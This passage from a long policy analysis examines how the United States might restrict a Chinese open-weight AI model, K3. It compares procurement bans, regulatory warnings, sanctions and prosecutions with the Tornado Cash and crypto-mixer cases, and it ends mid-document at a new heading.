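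The American defence act that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. By the summer of 2026, a ban across the federal government was still only a proposal, one of the measures officials suggested after K3, according to Just Security.

Procurement bans are fairly easy to enforce because the government signs the contracts and can inspect what it buys. They can also affect a contractor's other work. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and hospitals may not want to maintain two versions of its product, so it might drop Chinese models altogether. But a contractor can unknowingly break a ban, for example by using a supplier's programming tool that contains a modified Kimi model under another name.

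Companies that sell nothing to the government would not be affected.

### Warning companies without banning anything

Private companies have a strong financial reason to use Chinese models. Open Source For You reports that Coinbase, Uber, Cursor and Airbnb have adopted them to cut costs, and that Chinese services can cost about $0.18 per million tokens, while comparable American models cost roughly $4. K3, however, is much more expensive than the cheapest Chinese services.

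Officials have tried to offset that advantage by making the models seem risky. On 8 July 2026 the State Department warned American companies about Chinese AI, and congressional committees expanded investigations into Airbnb and Cursor over their use of it. After K3, officials also considered warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and rules requiring companies to disclose which models they use. An OpenAI executive recommended that every agency issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to The Stack's *Concerns grow that the US might actually "ban" open AI*.

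Such warnings can work without anyone being punished, because company lawyers look for risks in advance. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* advises businesses to check where a model comes from, whether its developer faces trade restrictions, and what they would do if the model became unavailable. It recommends treating foreign origin as one of these checks rather than a reason to refuse a model. A bank that has just received a letter from its regulator might be more likely to refuse, especially if a slightly worse American model would meet its needs.

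A company that hosts K3 itself also takes on legal risk that a supplier might otherwise share. Cooley notes that the company may have no one to compensate it if the model's output infringes a copyright or discriminates against a customer. Managed hosts may offer some protection. Warnings could therefore push cautious companies towards Amazon and Microsoft, where the government could later cut off their access to the model all at once.

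So far, the warnings have not deterred the largest companies. Amazon added K3 two months after Bessent's threat, and Microsoft announced K3.1 Pro in November. The warnings may have persuaded smaller or more heavily regulated companies not to use K3, but a company that quietly decides against it leaves no public record.

Similar pressure from American regulators slowed banks' move into cryptocurrency. Such pressure is harder to apply with AI, because few businesses that use AI depend on a regulator as banks do. Informal pressure is also unfair in a way that formal rules are not, because Airbnb cannot appeal against a warning or know which model would satisfy a committee.

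### Mollick and Chan on whether a ban would work

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI in business, has argued that a ban on corporate hosting and use would work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says it is "ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models" because anyone can get the weights on the internet.

Mollick and Chan can both be right about enforcement, because Mollick is talking about companies and Chan is talking about the model's files. If Congress made it illegal to host K3 or use it at work, Amazon and Fireworks would drop it within days, and most of their customers would not look for a way around the law. Auditors, disgruntled employees and customers' lawyers would catch some of those who did. But copies of K3 would remain on thousands of private drives and on servers in China, and no American official could remove them.

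Chan and Mollick are probably both right about the outcomes they describe. But Chan's wording is too strong if "ban" means a law that most businesses obey, since governments ban many things they cannot eliminate. And Mollick's argument doesn't help anyone who wants to keep K3 from hackers, who would ignore the ban.

A corporate ban would make sense if the aim were to deny Moonshot revenue, protect American developers from cheap competition, or keep Chinese-made code out of important companies. But businesses would pay more, and some would lose a tool for defending themselves, as Hugging Face would have in July. An exception for security work would avoid much of that harm, but somebody would have to decide which companies qualify.

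### Where the comparison with exchanges fails

Most bitcoin owners eventually have to go back to a bank or an exchange to get ordinary money, but a company that moves K3 from Bedrock to its own server never needs a host again, because it can directly use the code and answers the model produces.

A host's threat to close an account is also much weaker than an exchange's threat to freeze one, so customers have less reason to obey rules to avoid it. A customer whose exchange account is frozen is cut off from her savings. Closing a hosting account takes away only a service that other hosts sell and perhaps a few dollars of prepaid credit.

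For now, K3's users depend on hosts because the hardware costs $350,400 a year, far more than most of them would pay. This dependence is much less durable than a bitcoin owner's need for ordinary money, because model sizes and chip prices can change quickly. Users of a 30-billion-parameter model already don't need a host, since a gaming card is enough to run it.

A criminal who earns money with K3 still has to convert the proceeds. If a gang extorts a ransom in bitcoin, controls on cryptocurrency could catch the gang when it tries to spend the money, whether it used K3 or another model. They would not catch a spy who steals documents, or someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care about being paid.

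## Sanctions on software: Tornado Cash and model developers

From 2019, gangs that collected ransoms in cryptocurrency could use Tornado Cash to hide where the coins came from before cashing them out. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on Ethereum as a set of smart contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on the SDN List, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may not deal. Most users left, but the contracts kept running, and thieves were still using them three years later. Sanctions on an AI developer such as Moonshot would have a firmer legal basis than those on Tornado Cash and would cut off the developer's American income, but they probably wouldn't cover the copies of K3 that people already have.

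### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash breaks the trail between a user's old address and her new one in four steps, which Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe in more technical detail:

1. The user's computer picks a secret number and calculates a code from it.
2. She sends exactly 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, to the contract together with the code, which the contract adds to a public list.
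3. Days or weeks later, her computer produces a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the codes on the list. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address of her choice.

If 1,000 people have deposits waiting in the pool, any of them could be making the next withdrawal. Deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether go into separate pools, so the amount withdrawn doesn't reveal who deposited it. A user is therefore harder to trace when many other people use the mixer.

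In 2020 the developers gave up their own power to change the contracts. After that, nobody could switch them off without changing Ethereum itself. But most people reached the contracts through businesses that could refuse to help:

| Part of the service | Who can refuse | What happened after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Website for deposits and withdrawals | Its operators and web hosts | The main sites went offline |
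| Source code | GitHub | GitHub removed it, then put it back |
| Connection from a wallet to Ethereum | Wallet makers and network access firms | Several blocked requests or showed warnings |
| Supply of coins | Exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Some exchanges blocked transfers, and Circle froze the USDC in the contracts |
| Entry into the ledger | Firms that assemble blocks | Some refused and others carried on |
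| The contracts | Nobody | They kept running |

A determined user could get around most of these refusals by running a saved copy of the website on her own computer and connecting through her own Ethereum node. This takes some skill, so the refusals mainly stopped people who had little reason to persist.

### Why block builders could not stop it

Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks on Ethereum. They had the best chance of shutting Tornado Cash down, because a withdrawal has no effect until it is in the ledger. For each block, a randomly selected participant, the proposer, picks one of the builders' candidates, usually the one that pays the most.

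*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed the 12 largest block builders, which made about 79 per cent of blocks. For the first year of the sanctions, most of them kept including Tornado Cash transactions. When a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders stopped. From then until early December, Titan Builder processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 firms handled.

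Titan had made 10.6 per cent of all blocks since it started that February. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if only Titan accepted a withdrawal, the average wait would be:

12 seconds ÷ 0.106 = 113 seconds

If the willing builders made only 1 per cent of blocks, the wait would be 20 minutes, and a thief can easily wait that long. Brownworth and colleagues rightly point out that Ethereum's resistance to censorship depended heavily on one firm, and they call it fragile for that reason. But anyone can become a builder, and a proposer can assemble a block without one, so a government would have to persuade practically all of them to refuse.

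Brownworth and colleagues also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid proposers 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees than other blocks. They conclude from this that the firms involved acted on principle rather than for money. Some probably did, but others may not have bothered to filter their blocks.

### From the listing to the delisting

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs American sanctions, listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. It said people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The analytics company Elliptic pointed out that $7 billion was roughly the total that had ever passed through the mixer, including lawful money. In November OFAC listed Tornado Cash again, this time also citing support for the North Korean government.

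The listing's scope was unclear. The EFF, a digital rights group, noted that "Tornado Cash" could mean the open-source project, the code on GitHub or the contracts on the blockchain. As a precaution, GitHub removed the code on the day of the listing and suspended the accounts of people who had worked on it.

GitHub had gone further than the Treasury required. On 13 September the Treasury explained that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the code, according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. They still could not use the contracts. GitHub restored the code later that month, about six weeks after removing it.

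Six users had meanwhile sued the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case Coinbase paid for. American sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so the Treasury had to show that the contracts were property and that a foreign person had an interest in them.

A federal judge in Texas accepted both points in August 2023. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that he gave great weight to the Treasury's definition of property. He also found that the organisation of token holders that ran Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because these earned it money.

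The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. It gave the Treasury's definition no special weight, because the Supreme Court had recently told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The court held that property must be something a person can own, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024). Nobody can own the unchangeable contracts, because not even the developers can alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The judges left it to Congress to update the 1977 law.

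The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, describes it as a decision about immutable contracts under particular sanctions laws. A contract that an operator can update or disconnect may still count as property. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) treats this distinction as the main lesson for programmers. The decision also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

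The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, and the following month the Texas judge permanently barred it from enforcing the listing. Criminal law still applied to the people involved, and in August a jury convicted the co-founder Roman Storm of one offence.

### How far use fell

Several groups have measured the effect of the sanctions, finding falls of between 48 and 97 per cent. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* is by Wu and Bear (2026) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which also produced the map of bitcoin mining. Chainalysis published its figure in early 2023.

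| Source | What they counted | Periods compared | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Value of deposits | 30 days after the listing against the period before | 68% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions in four Ethereum pools | January 2020 to the listing, against the listing to December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Before the listing, against one month after | Over 90% |
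| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions in the main Tornado Cash contracts | Not stated | 97% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions in all privacy tools on Ethereum's main network | All the time before the sanctions, against the time under them | 48% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline period. Brownworth and colleagues averaged weekly activity over more than two and a half years before the listing, including the early months when few people used the mixer. Compared with that average, deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341.

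Cristodaro and colleagues report a far higher starting point for Ethereum, an average of more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. This cannot be a true average, because they counted only 201,751 deposits on Ethereum up to June 2025. Even if all of them had come between January 2020 and the listing, the average would have been under 1,500 a week. The reported averages probably describe the busiest weeks. If the combined 6,000 transactions a week was the peak, the 648 that Brownworth and colleagues found afterwards would be a fall of 89 per cent, and the two studies' results would nearly match.

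Wu and Bear's 97 per cent is probably also a fall from a high point to a low one, since they present it as the immediate impact. Their 48 per cent covers other privacy tools, some of which gained users after the listing. It also leaves out cheaper networks built on Ethereum, which handled almost half of all mixing by 2025. Total use of mixers therefore fell by less than 48 per cent, or may even have recovered.

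Tornado Cash itself seems to have fallen by about 70 per cent from its long-run average, or 90 per cent from its peak. The listing evidently came as a surprise, because the price of TORN, the token that gives holders a vote on the project, peaked the day before and then fell by about 60 per cent within days. Dutch police also arrested one of the developers in Amsterdam that same week, which contributed to the decline because it would have frightened users even without sanctions.

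### The coins that stayed in the pools

A user hides among all the deposits still waiting in the pool, however old they are, so privacy can hold up even when there are fewer transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that after an initial rush to withdraw, deposits gradually built up again. The average number waiting was higher under the sanctions than before in three of the four pools, and lower only in the 100-ether pool. Wu and Bear also found that users kept putting in more than they took out.

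Cristodaro and colleagues report the opposite. They write that the Ethereum pools held over 200,000 ether, lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and were still shrinking in 2025. Their own table does not fit this account. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool gives the amount left on 19 June 2025:

| Pool | Deposits not yet withdrawn | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 4,139 | 414 |
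| 1 ether | 2,944 | 2,944 |
| 10 ether | 1,531 | 15,310 |
| 100 ether | 1,294 | 129,400 |
| Total | 9,908 | 148,068 |

A total of 148,000 is at least a quarter below the earlier peak but far more than a third of 200,000, so the other two studies are more convincing on this point.

The fall in traffic did make it harder to hide large sums. A thief with 10,000 stolen ether has to make 100 deposits in the largest pool. Those would have made up 8 per cent of an average week's deposits across all four pools before the sanctions, and a third afterwards. When traffic is low, investigators have a much better chance of matching 100 deposits to the 100 withdrawals that follow.

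Cristodaro and colleagues found no rebound in the use of Tornado Cash in the first three months after the sanctions ended, although their abstract mentions a partial one. By then many people had switched to other tools, and Storm's trial had not yet begun.

### Who left and who stayed

Before the sanctions, most of the money in Tornado Cash was probably lawful. Wu and Bear cite a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that estimated about 70 per cent of it was not illicit. People had ordinary reasons to use a mixer. For example, someone paid in ether may not want her employer to see what she buys.

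If 70 per cent was right, the 68 per cent fall in deposits says surprisingly little about crime. Out of every $100 deposited before the listing, $32 was left, and it could have come from very different mixes of people:

| | Lawful | Illicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | $70 | $30 | $100 |
| Afterwards, if everyone cut back equally | $22 | $10 | $32 |
| Afterwards, if no criminal left | $2 | $30 | $32 |

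Data on where depositors got their coins suggest the truth lies in between. Wu and Bear found that before the sanctions, about 14 per cent of depositors had funded their addresses from an exchange, compared with under 3 per cent afterwards. Exchanges usually check their customers' identities, so thieves prefer to avoid them.

Brownworth and colleagues found that the number of new deposit addresses fell from about 297 a week to 70. If the same percentages applied to new addresses, those funded from an exchange fell from about 42 a week to 2, or 95 per cent, and all the others fell from 255 to 68, or 73 per cent. Cautious customers left at a higher rate, but most other people left too. Some customers may have stayed but moved their coins through a private wallet first, because exchanges had started to block direct transfers.

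Not all thieves stopped using Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study, *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, which found that attackers used it in 78 per cent of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025. That figure counts a small theft the same as a huge one. Wu and Bear also report that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had mostly given up mixers and were instead moving money between blockchains and through decentralised exchanges. The sanctions and the closure of rival mixers probably slowed the largest thieves somewhat and cost them some money.

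Many lawful users switched to Railgun, which grew from 13 per cent of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network in 2022 to about 70 per cent in 2025. Since 2023 Railgun has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to thefts and sanctions. A user can later prove to an exchange that her coins passed the check, without revealing anything else. This was arguably the best result of the sanctions, although users now depend on the companies that keep the lists.

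The effect also spread well beyond the people bound by the sanctions. American sanctions mostly apply to Americans and to business in the United States, but use of Tornado Cash fell about as steeply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker links to American firms, as on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this is because the same wallets serve all three networks.

### Two ways to list Moonshot

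Moonshot would be legally easier to sanction than Tornado Cash, because nobody doubts that a company with staff, bank accounts and contracts can own property. The executive order that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash also covers companies that profit from trade secrets stolen by hacking. The administration could argue that Moonshot did this by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot could reply that answers Anthropic sells to its customers are not secrets.

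The government could put Moonshot on the SDN List, the Entity List or both. An SDN listing blocks almost all dealings with a company, in both directions, while an Entity List entry restricts only what others may supply to it.

| Activity | Moonshot on the SDN List | Moonshot on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon hosts K3 and shares the revenue | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An American company buys access from Moonshot | Forbidden | Allowed |
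| An American firm sells Moonshot chips or software | Forbidden | Needs a licence, usually refused |
| Hugging Face gives Moonshot an account | Forbidden | Mostly allowed |
| An American company runs files it already has | Probably allowed, but untested | Allowed |
| A Chinese company runs K3 in China | Not covered | Not covered |

An SDN listing for Moonshot would seriously threaten any American company that has a contract with it. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can fine companies that break the rules by accident. Amazon would have to stop paying Moonshot and would surely remove K3 from Bedrock.

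K3's licence would make the listing more effective against large hosts, because they need an agreement with Moonshot and sanctions would forbid them to sign one. A large host that kept offering K3 would then be breaking the licence. A small host needs no such agreement, so it might be able to continue legally, although its bank and customers might not want to take the risk.

An Entity List entry would affect K3's users much less. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes the recent entries for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that deals in Nvidia chips, and six other companies. Each entry requires a licence for all items covered by American export rules, and officials will presume that they should refuse it. Such an entry would not stop an American from downloading a model that a listed company has published.

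Z.ai is the best evidence for this. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai kept publishing models, Amazon still hosted them, and Hugging Face used one to investigate its break-in. The listing may have made it harder for Z.ai to get chips, but it did not stop Americans from using the models.

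### Whether sanctions would cover published weights

No court has decided whether sanctions on a developer extend to weights it has already published. The nearest precedent is the Treasury's guidance on Tornado Cash, which allowed Americans to read, copy and publish the code but not to use the contracts. People can run K3's files as well as read them, so the Treasury could try to draw a similar line for weights.

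*Van Loon* would only partly help an American who already has K3. Moonshot cannot alter or delete her copy, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not alter the contracts. But Moonshot still claims rights over the files through its licence, so the Treasury could argue that Moonshot has an interest in them. This argument is stronger for K3 than for DeepSeek's R1, whose permissive licence leaves DeepSeek few rights to claim.

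Users have a second defence. Since 1988, Congress has barred the president from using emergency sanctions powers to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Weights are literally information, but a judge might see a program that can attack computers as very different from a film. Whether the constitutional protection of speech also applies is a separate question.

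Companies might stop using K3 before any court ruled. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub removed code it was allowed to keep, and wallets blocked the service even on networks with few American links. If the Treasury listed Moonshot, Hugging Face would have to close Moonshot's account and would probably delete K3 too, at least until it got guidance. Company lawyers would similarly advise deleting copies on private servers. It seems plausible that American business use of K3 would fall by 70 to 90 per cent, similar to the fall in use of Tornado Cash.

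People who kept using K3 under sanctions would lose less than those who kept using Tornado Cash did. When other people left the mixer, the remaining users had fewer deposits to hide among, but K3 would be just as useful to someone if others stopped using it. Foreign users would also rely less on American companies, because they can get K3 from ModelScope or use it on Alibaba Cloud, while Tornado Cash users often depended on American wallets and access firms.

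A listing could even make the remaining users harder to watch, because customers who moved K3 from Bedrock to their own servers would no longer appear in Amazon's records of who uses it. The US government would also lose some influence over Moonshot, which has reason to cooperate on safety testing while it hopes to earn money from American cloud providers.

### What the United States has done since July 2026

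Bessent threatened sanctions within five days of K3's announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Uren took that week's posts by Bessent and Kratsios as a coordinated signal that the administration had settled its internal debate. By early December, the administration had not announced a listing of Moonshot.

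In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The advisory did not prohibit anything, and Amazon began offering K3 less than two weeks later.

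The first sanctions over stolen AI technology came on 19 October and targeted other companies. The State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, along with the incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. In January, a jury had convicted Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets, although the judge later threw out the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

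These sanctions show a third way to list Moonshot. They are based on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The companies are not on the SDN List, but the effect is similar. Their property is blocked and Americans may not deal with them "except for the importation of goods", according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They also lose access to dollar payments and large American loans.

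The goods exception might not help someone who downloads weights, because American courts have sometimes read trade laws as covering only physical things. The government would also have to show that distillation is theft of trade secrets. Theft was much easier to show in Ding's case, because he had copied confidential files from his employer.

In November the administration targeted companies that supply Chinese developers with computing power. Days after its new rule on rented chips took effect, it added Megaspeed and the six other firms to the Entity List. The listing notice cites a "significant risk" that the firms would divert chips but does not say that any had done so. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

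Pressure on Moonshot's suppliers may slow the company more than listing Moonshot itself. People familiar with the company told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that it usually takes six months between major releases and expected to need a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. One of the sources thought the new chip rules could delay the model into 2027.

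These sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, since a Chinese company that wants the rules relaxed benefits from reports of the damage they do. Z.ai also published GLM-5.4 that same month by improving an older, smaller model. Even so, a six-month delay would be longer than the lag between open and closed models on most measures. The delay would affect only models Moonshot has not yet trained, and K3 and K3.1 Pro would remain as easy to download as before.

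## Prosecuting the people who write and run the software

Police could arrest the people who wrote Tornado Cash's smart contracts, even though sanctions could not switch the contracts off. Between 2021 and 2024, police in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal arrested five people who created three cryptocurrency mixers, and courts have convicted all five of at least one offence. American prosecutors relied heavily on what the defendants did besides programming, such as running servers, collecting fees and advertising to criminals. A developer who only publishes a model's weights does none of these things, so the same laws would probably not apply.

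### What counts as transmitting money

In the United States, a business that takes money from one person and passes it to another must register with FinCEN, and most states also require a licence. Running an "unlicensed money transmitting business" is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence also covers such a business, whether or not it has a licence, if it moves money that the defendant knows came from crime.

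In 2019 FinCEN explained how these rules apply to mixers. Somebody who accepts customers' coins and sends them on anonymously is transmitting money, while somebody who only supplies software for doing so is not. But a programmer can write the software, run the server or website people use it through, and earn money from it without ever holding a customer's coins.

| Defendant | Mixer | Held users' coins? | Sentence |
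|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Sterlingov | Bitcoin Fog | Yes | 12 years 6 months |
| Keonne Rodriguez | Samourai Wallet | No | 5 years |
| William Hill | Samourai Wallet | No | 4 years |
| Roman Storm | Tornado Cash | No | None yet, partial retrial due in April 2027 |
| Alexey Pertsev | Tornado Cash | No | 5 years 4 months, under appeal |

### The American cases

Sterlingov's case was the most straightforward. Customers sent bitcoin to a pool he controlled, and he paid them back from it for a fee. He advertised Bitcoin Fog to people with "real problems for the law", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*). His lawyers challenged the evidence that he was the operator, which came partly from tracing payments on the blockchain. In September 2026 a federal appeals court found that evidence reliable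 enough and upheld his conviction, Law360 reported (*DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The ruling has little bearing on programmers who never touch customers' money.

Samourai's users kept their own private keys. Samourai's server arranged for groups of users to exchange coins in batches, so outsiders could not tell whose coins were whose. Prosecutors' notes, which the defence made public in May 2025, show that FinCEN staff had told them two years earlier that Samourai probably did not need to register, because it did not hold users' coins.

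Prosecutors had better evidence of what Samourai's founders intended. Hill recommended the service on a criminal forum to someone asking how to clean "dirty BTC", and Rodriguez publicly invited the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to it. In a private message, Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). Both founders went to prison even though only about 12 per cent of the money that passed through the service ($237 million of $2 billion) was traceable to crime.

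The IRS's *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged* (2024) lists money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison, among the original charges. In July 2025 both men instead pleaded guilty to conspiring to transmit criminal money. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether someone can transmit coins without holding them.

Storm went to trial on three conspiracy charges: laundering money, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and breaking sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury found him guilty of the second but could not agree on the other two (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The verdict form has no question about which of his acts persuaded the jury, so the verdict does not show whether writing the contracts would have been enough to convict him.

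Prosecutors had given the jury more than that. Storm and his co-founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). Storm also kept the service running after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for one of the largest thefts whose proceeds were passing through it.

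In September 2025 Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. At a hearing the following April, his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary people did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, objected that the government's theory sets no limit, so ordinary work on a tool can become a crime once enough criminals use it. The objection is fair, since prosecutors have never said how much criminal use would make that work a crime.

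Storm's lawyers also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. The comparison has some force, because copyright owners had warned Cox about particular customers. However, *Cox* was a civil copyright case, whereas the offence of transmitting criminal money depends on what the defendant knew. The appeals court above Failla has also read that offence broadly, ruling that swapping bitcoin for cash in person can count as transmitting money, as Harris (2026) explains in *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*. But a trader who does this handles the money himself, so Storm can still argue that his case is different.

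Failla had not ruled by late August 2026, when she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges to 26 April 2027. Storm could get up to 40 years if convicted of both, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

The Block also reported that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, had earned fees from Tornado Cash in 2022 as a relayer. A relayer submits a user's withdrawal for a fee, so the user need not pay the network's charge from an address that might identify her. Storm called his prosecution a double standard. He has a point, because a relayer plays a direct part in each withdrawal, while the author of an unchangeable contract does not. Prosecutors could answer that they charged Storm for what he knew and how he ran the whole service.

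### Pertsev and the duty to design against abuse

Dutch prosecutors charged Pertsev with money laundering itself, so the court did not need to decide whether he was transmitting money. He argued that he had wanted to offer people privacy and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. In May 2024 the court rejected both arguments. It held that Tornado Cash itself did the laundering and that its makers were fully responsible for how it worked. If Pertsev had wanted to be able to stop abuse, "he should have built it in", according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

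The judges convicted him for his conduct as well as his code. He had kept improving the mixer until his arrest, while discussing thefts in chat groups and brushing off victims who asked for help. But under the judges' reasoning, a developer cannot use the lack of an off switch as a defence, because the developer chose to leave it out. In the United States, the lack of an off switch helped to free the contracts from sanctions.

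Dutch lawyers have criticised the judgment. A commentary quoted in BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* argues that the judgment does not properly establish what Pertsev knew about the stolen money when he committed each act. When he wrote the early code, he could hardly have known about a theft that took place two years later.

His appeal had no hearing date by mid-2026, though the moderator of an industry panel hoped for one in 2027, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) from the DeFi Education Fund, an American group that campaigns for cryptocurrency developers. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, told the panel that blaming him was like blaming a car manufacturer for a getaway. The comparison is a little too generous, because everyone who used Tornado Cash wanted to hide where their coins had been, though mostly for lawful reasons, and few people buy a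 car to escape from the police.

### A softer policy in Washington

The Trump administration has said it wants fewer cases like these. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to stop targeting mixers, exchanges and wallets for what their users did, or for breaking regulations unknowingly. He also disbanded the Justice Department's cryptocurrency enforcement team. Storm's prosecutors then dropped the part of their case about failing to register, but kept the claim that he had knowingly moved criminal money.

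Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said writing code without bad intent was not a crime. He promised that the department would not bring new charges of transmitting criminal money if the software was truly decentralised, only automated payments between users and gave no third party control of their coins.

The promise covered only new charges, and prosecutors later asked to retry Storm. The Samourai founders also went to prison that winter. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) called their case one of the rare cryptocurrency prosecutions under Trump. A future attorney general could drop the policy at any time, and might do so while today's developers can still be charged, since federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges.

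Only Congress could give developers lasting protection. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would stop regulators from treating developers who do not control users' coins as money transmitters. Democrats and a handful of Republicans blocked the bill in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the vote to take it up was 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending on 22 October. The vote is a poor guide to support for protecting developers, because most of the bill concerns other matters. The Senate has until early January to pass it.

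Even if the protection became law, it would not cover everything in these cases. A developer who encouraged thieves to use a wallet could still be charged with conspiring to launder money.

### What the arrests stopped

Bitcoin Fog ran for almost ten years and closed when police arrested Sterlingov, because he had been running it himself. The Samourai arrests in April 2024 also shut down its mixing service, because the authorities seized the servers. But the code was open source, and anonymous developers used it to build a new wallet, Ashigaru, which restarted the mixing service in 2025. Tornado Cash's contracts never stopped, because they could run without Pertsev or Storm.

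The arrests also affected developers who faced no charges. Within days of the Samourai arrests, the French company ACINQ announced it would withdraw its Phoenix bitcoin wallet from American app stores. The company behind another mixing wallet, Wasabi, closed its mixing service that June, although outsiders soon set up replacements. Phoenix returned to the United States in April 2025, shortly after Blanche's instructions. The timing suggests that companies prosecutors can identify and locate follow prosecution policy closely.

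There is no good measurement of how many projects never started. At the Dutch panel, a lawyer for the Ethereum privacy company Aztec Labs warned that founders would avoid the Netherlands and the EU, but companies like Aztec want looser rules. Privacy software did not disappear. In the same years, Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of stolen coins, became the most used mixer on Ethereum's main network. Prosecutions may have encouraged that design, because a developer who screens out thieves can answer the Dutch court's main criticism. But sanctions and the exchanges' own rules also pushed users in that direction.

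Prosecutors also had to take the defendants into custody. Police arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport, and Portugal extradited Hill. Tornado Cash's third founder, Roman Semenov, is a Russian citizen, and the American case against him was still open in August 2025, according to Willkie (2025). Moonshot's engineers in Beijing would be just as hard to arrest unless they travelled.

### Publishing, hosting and adapting a model

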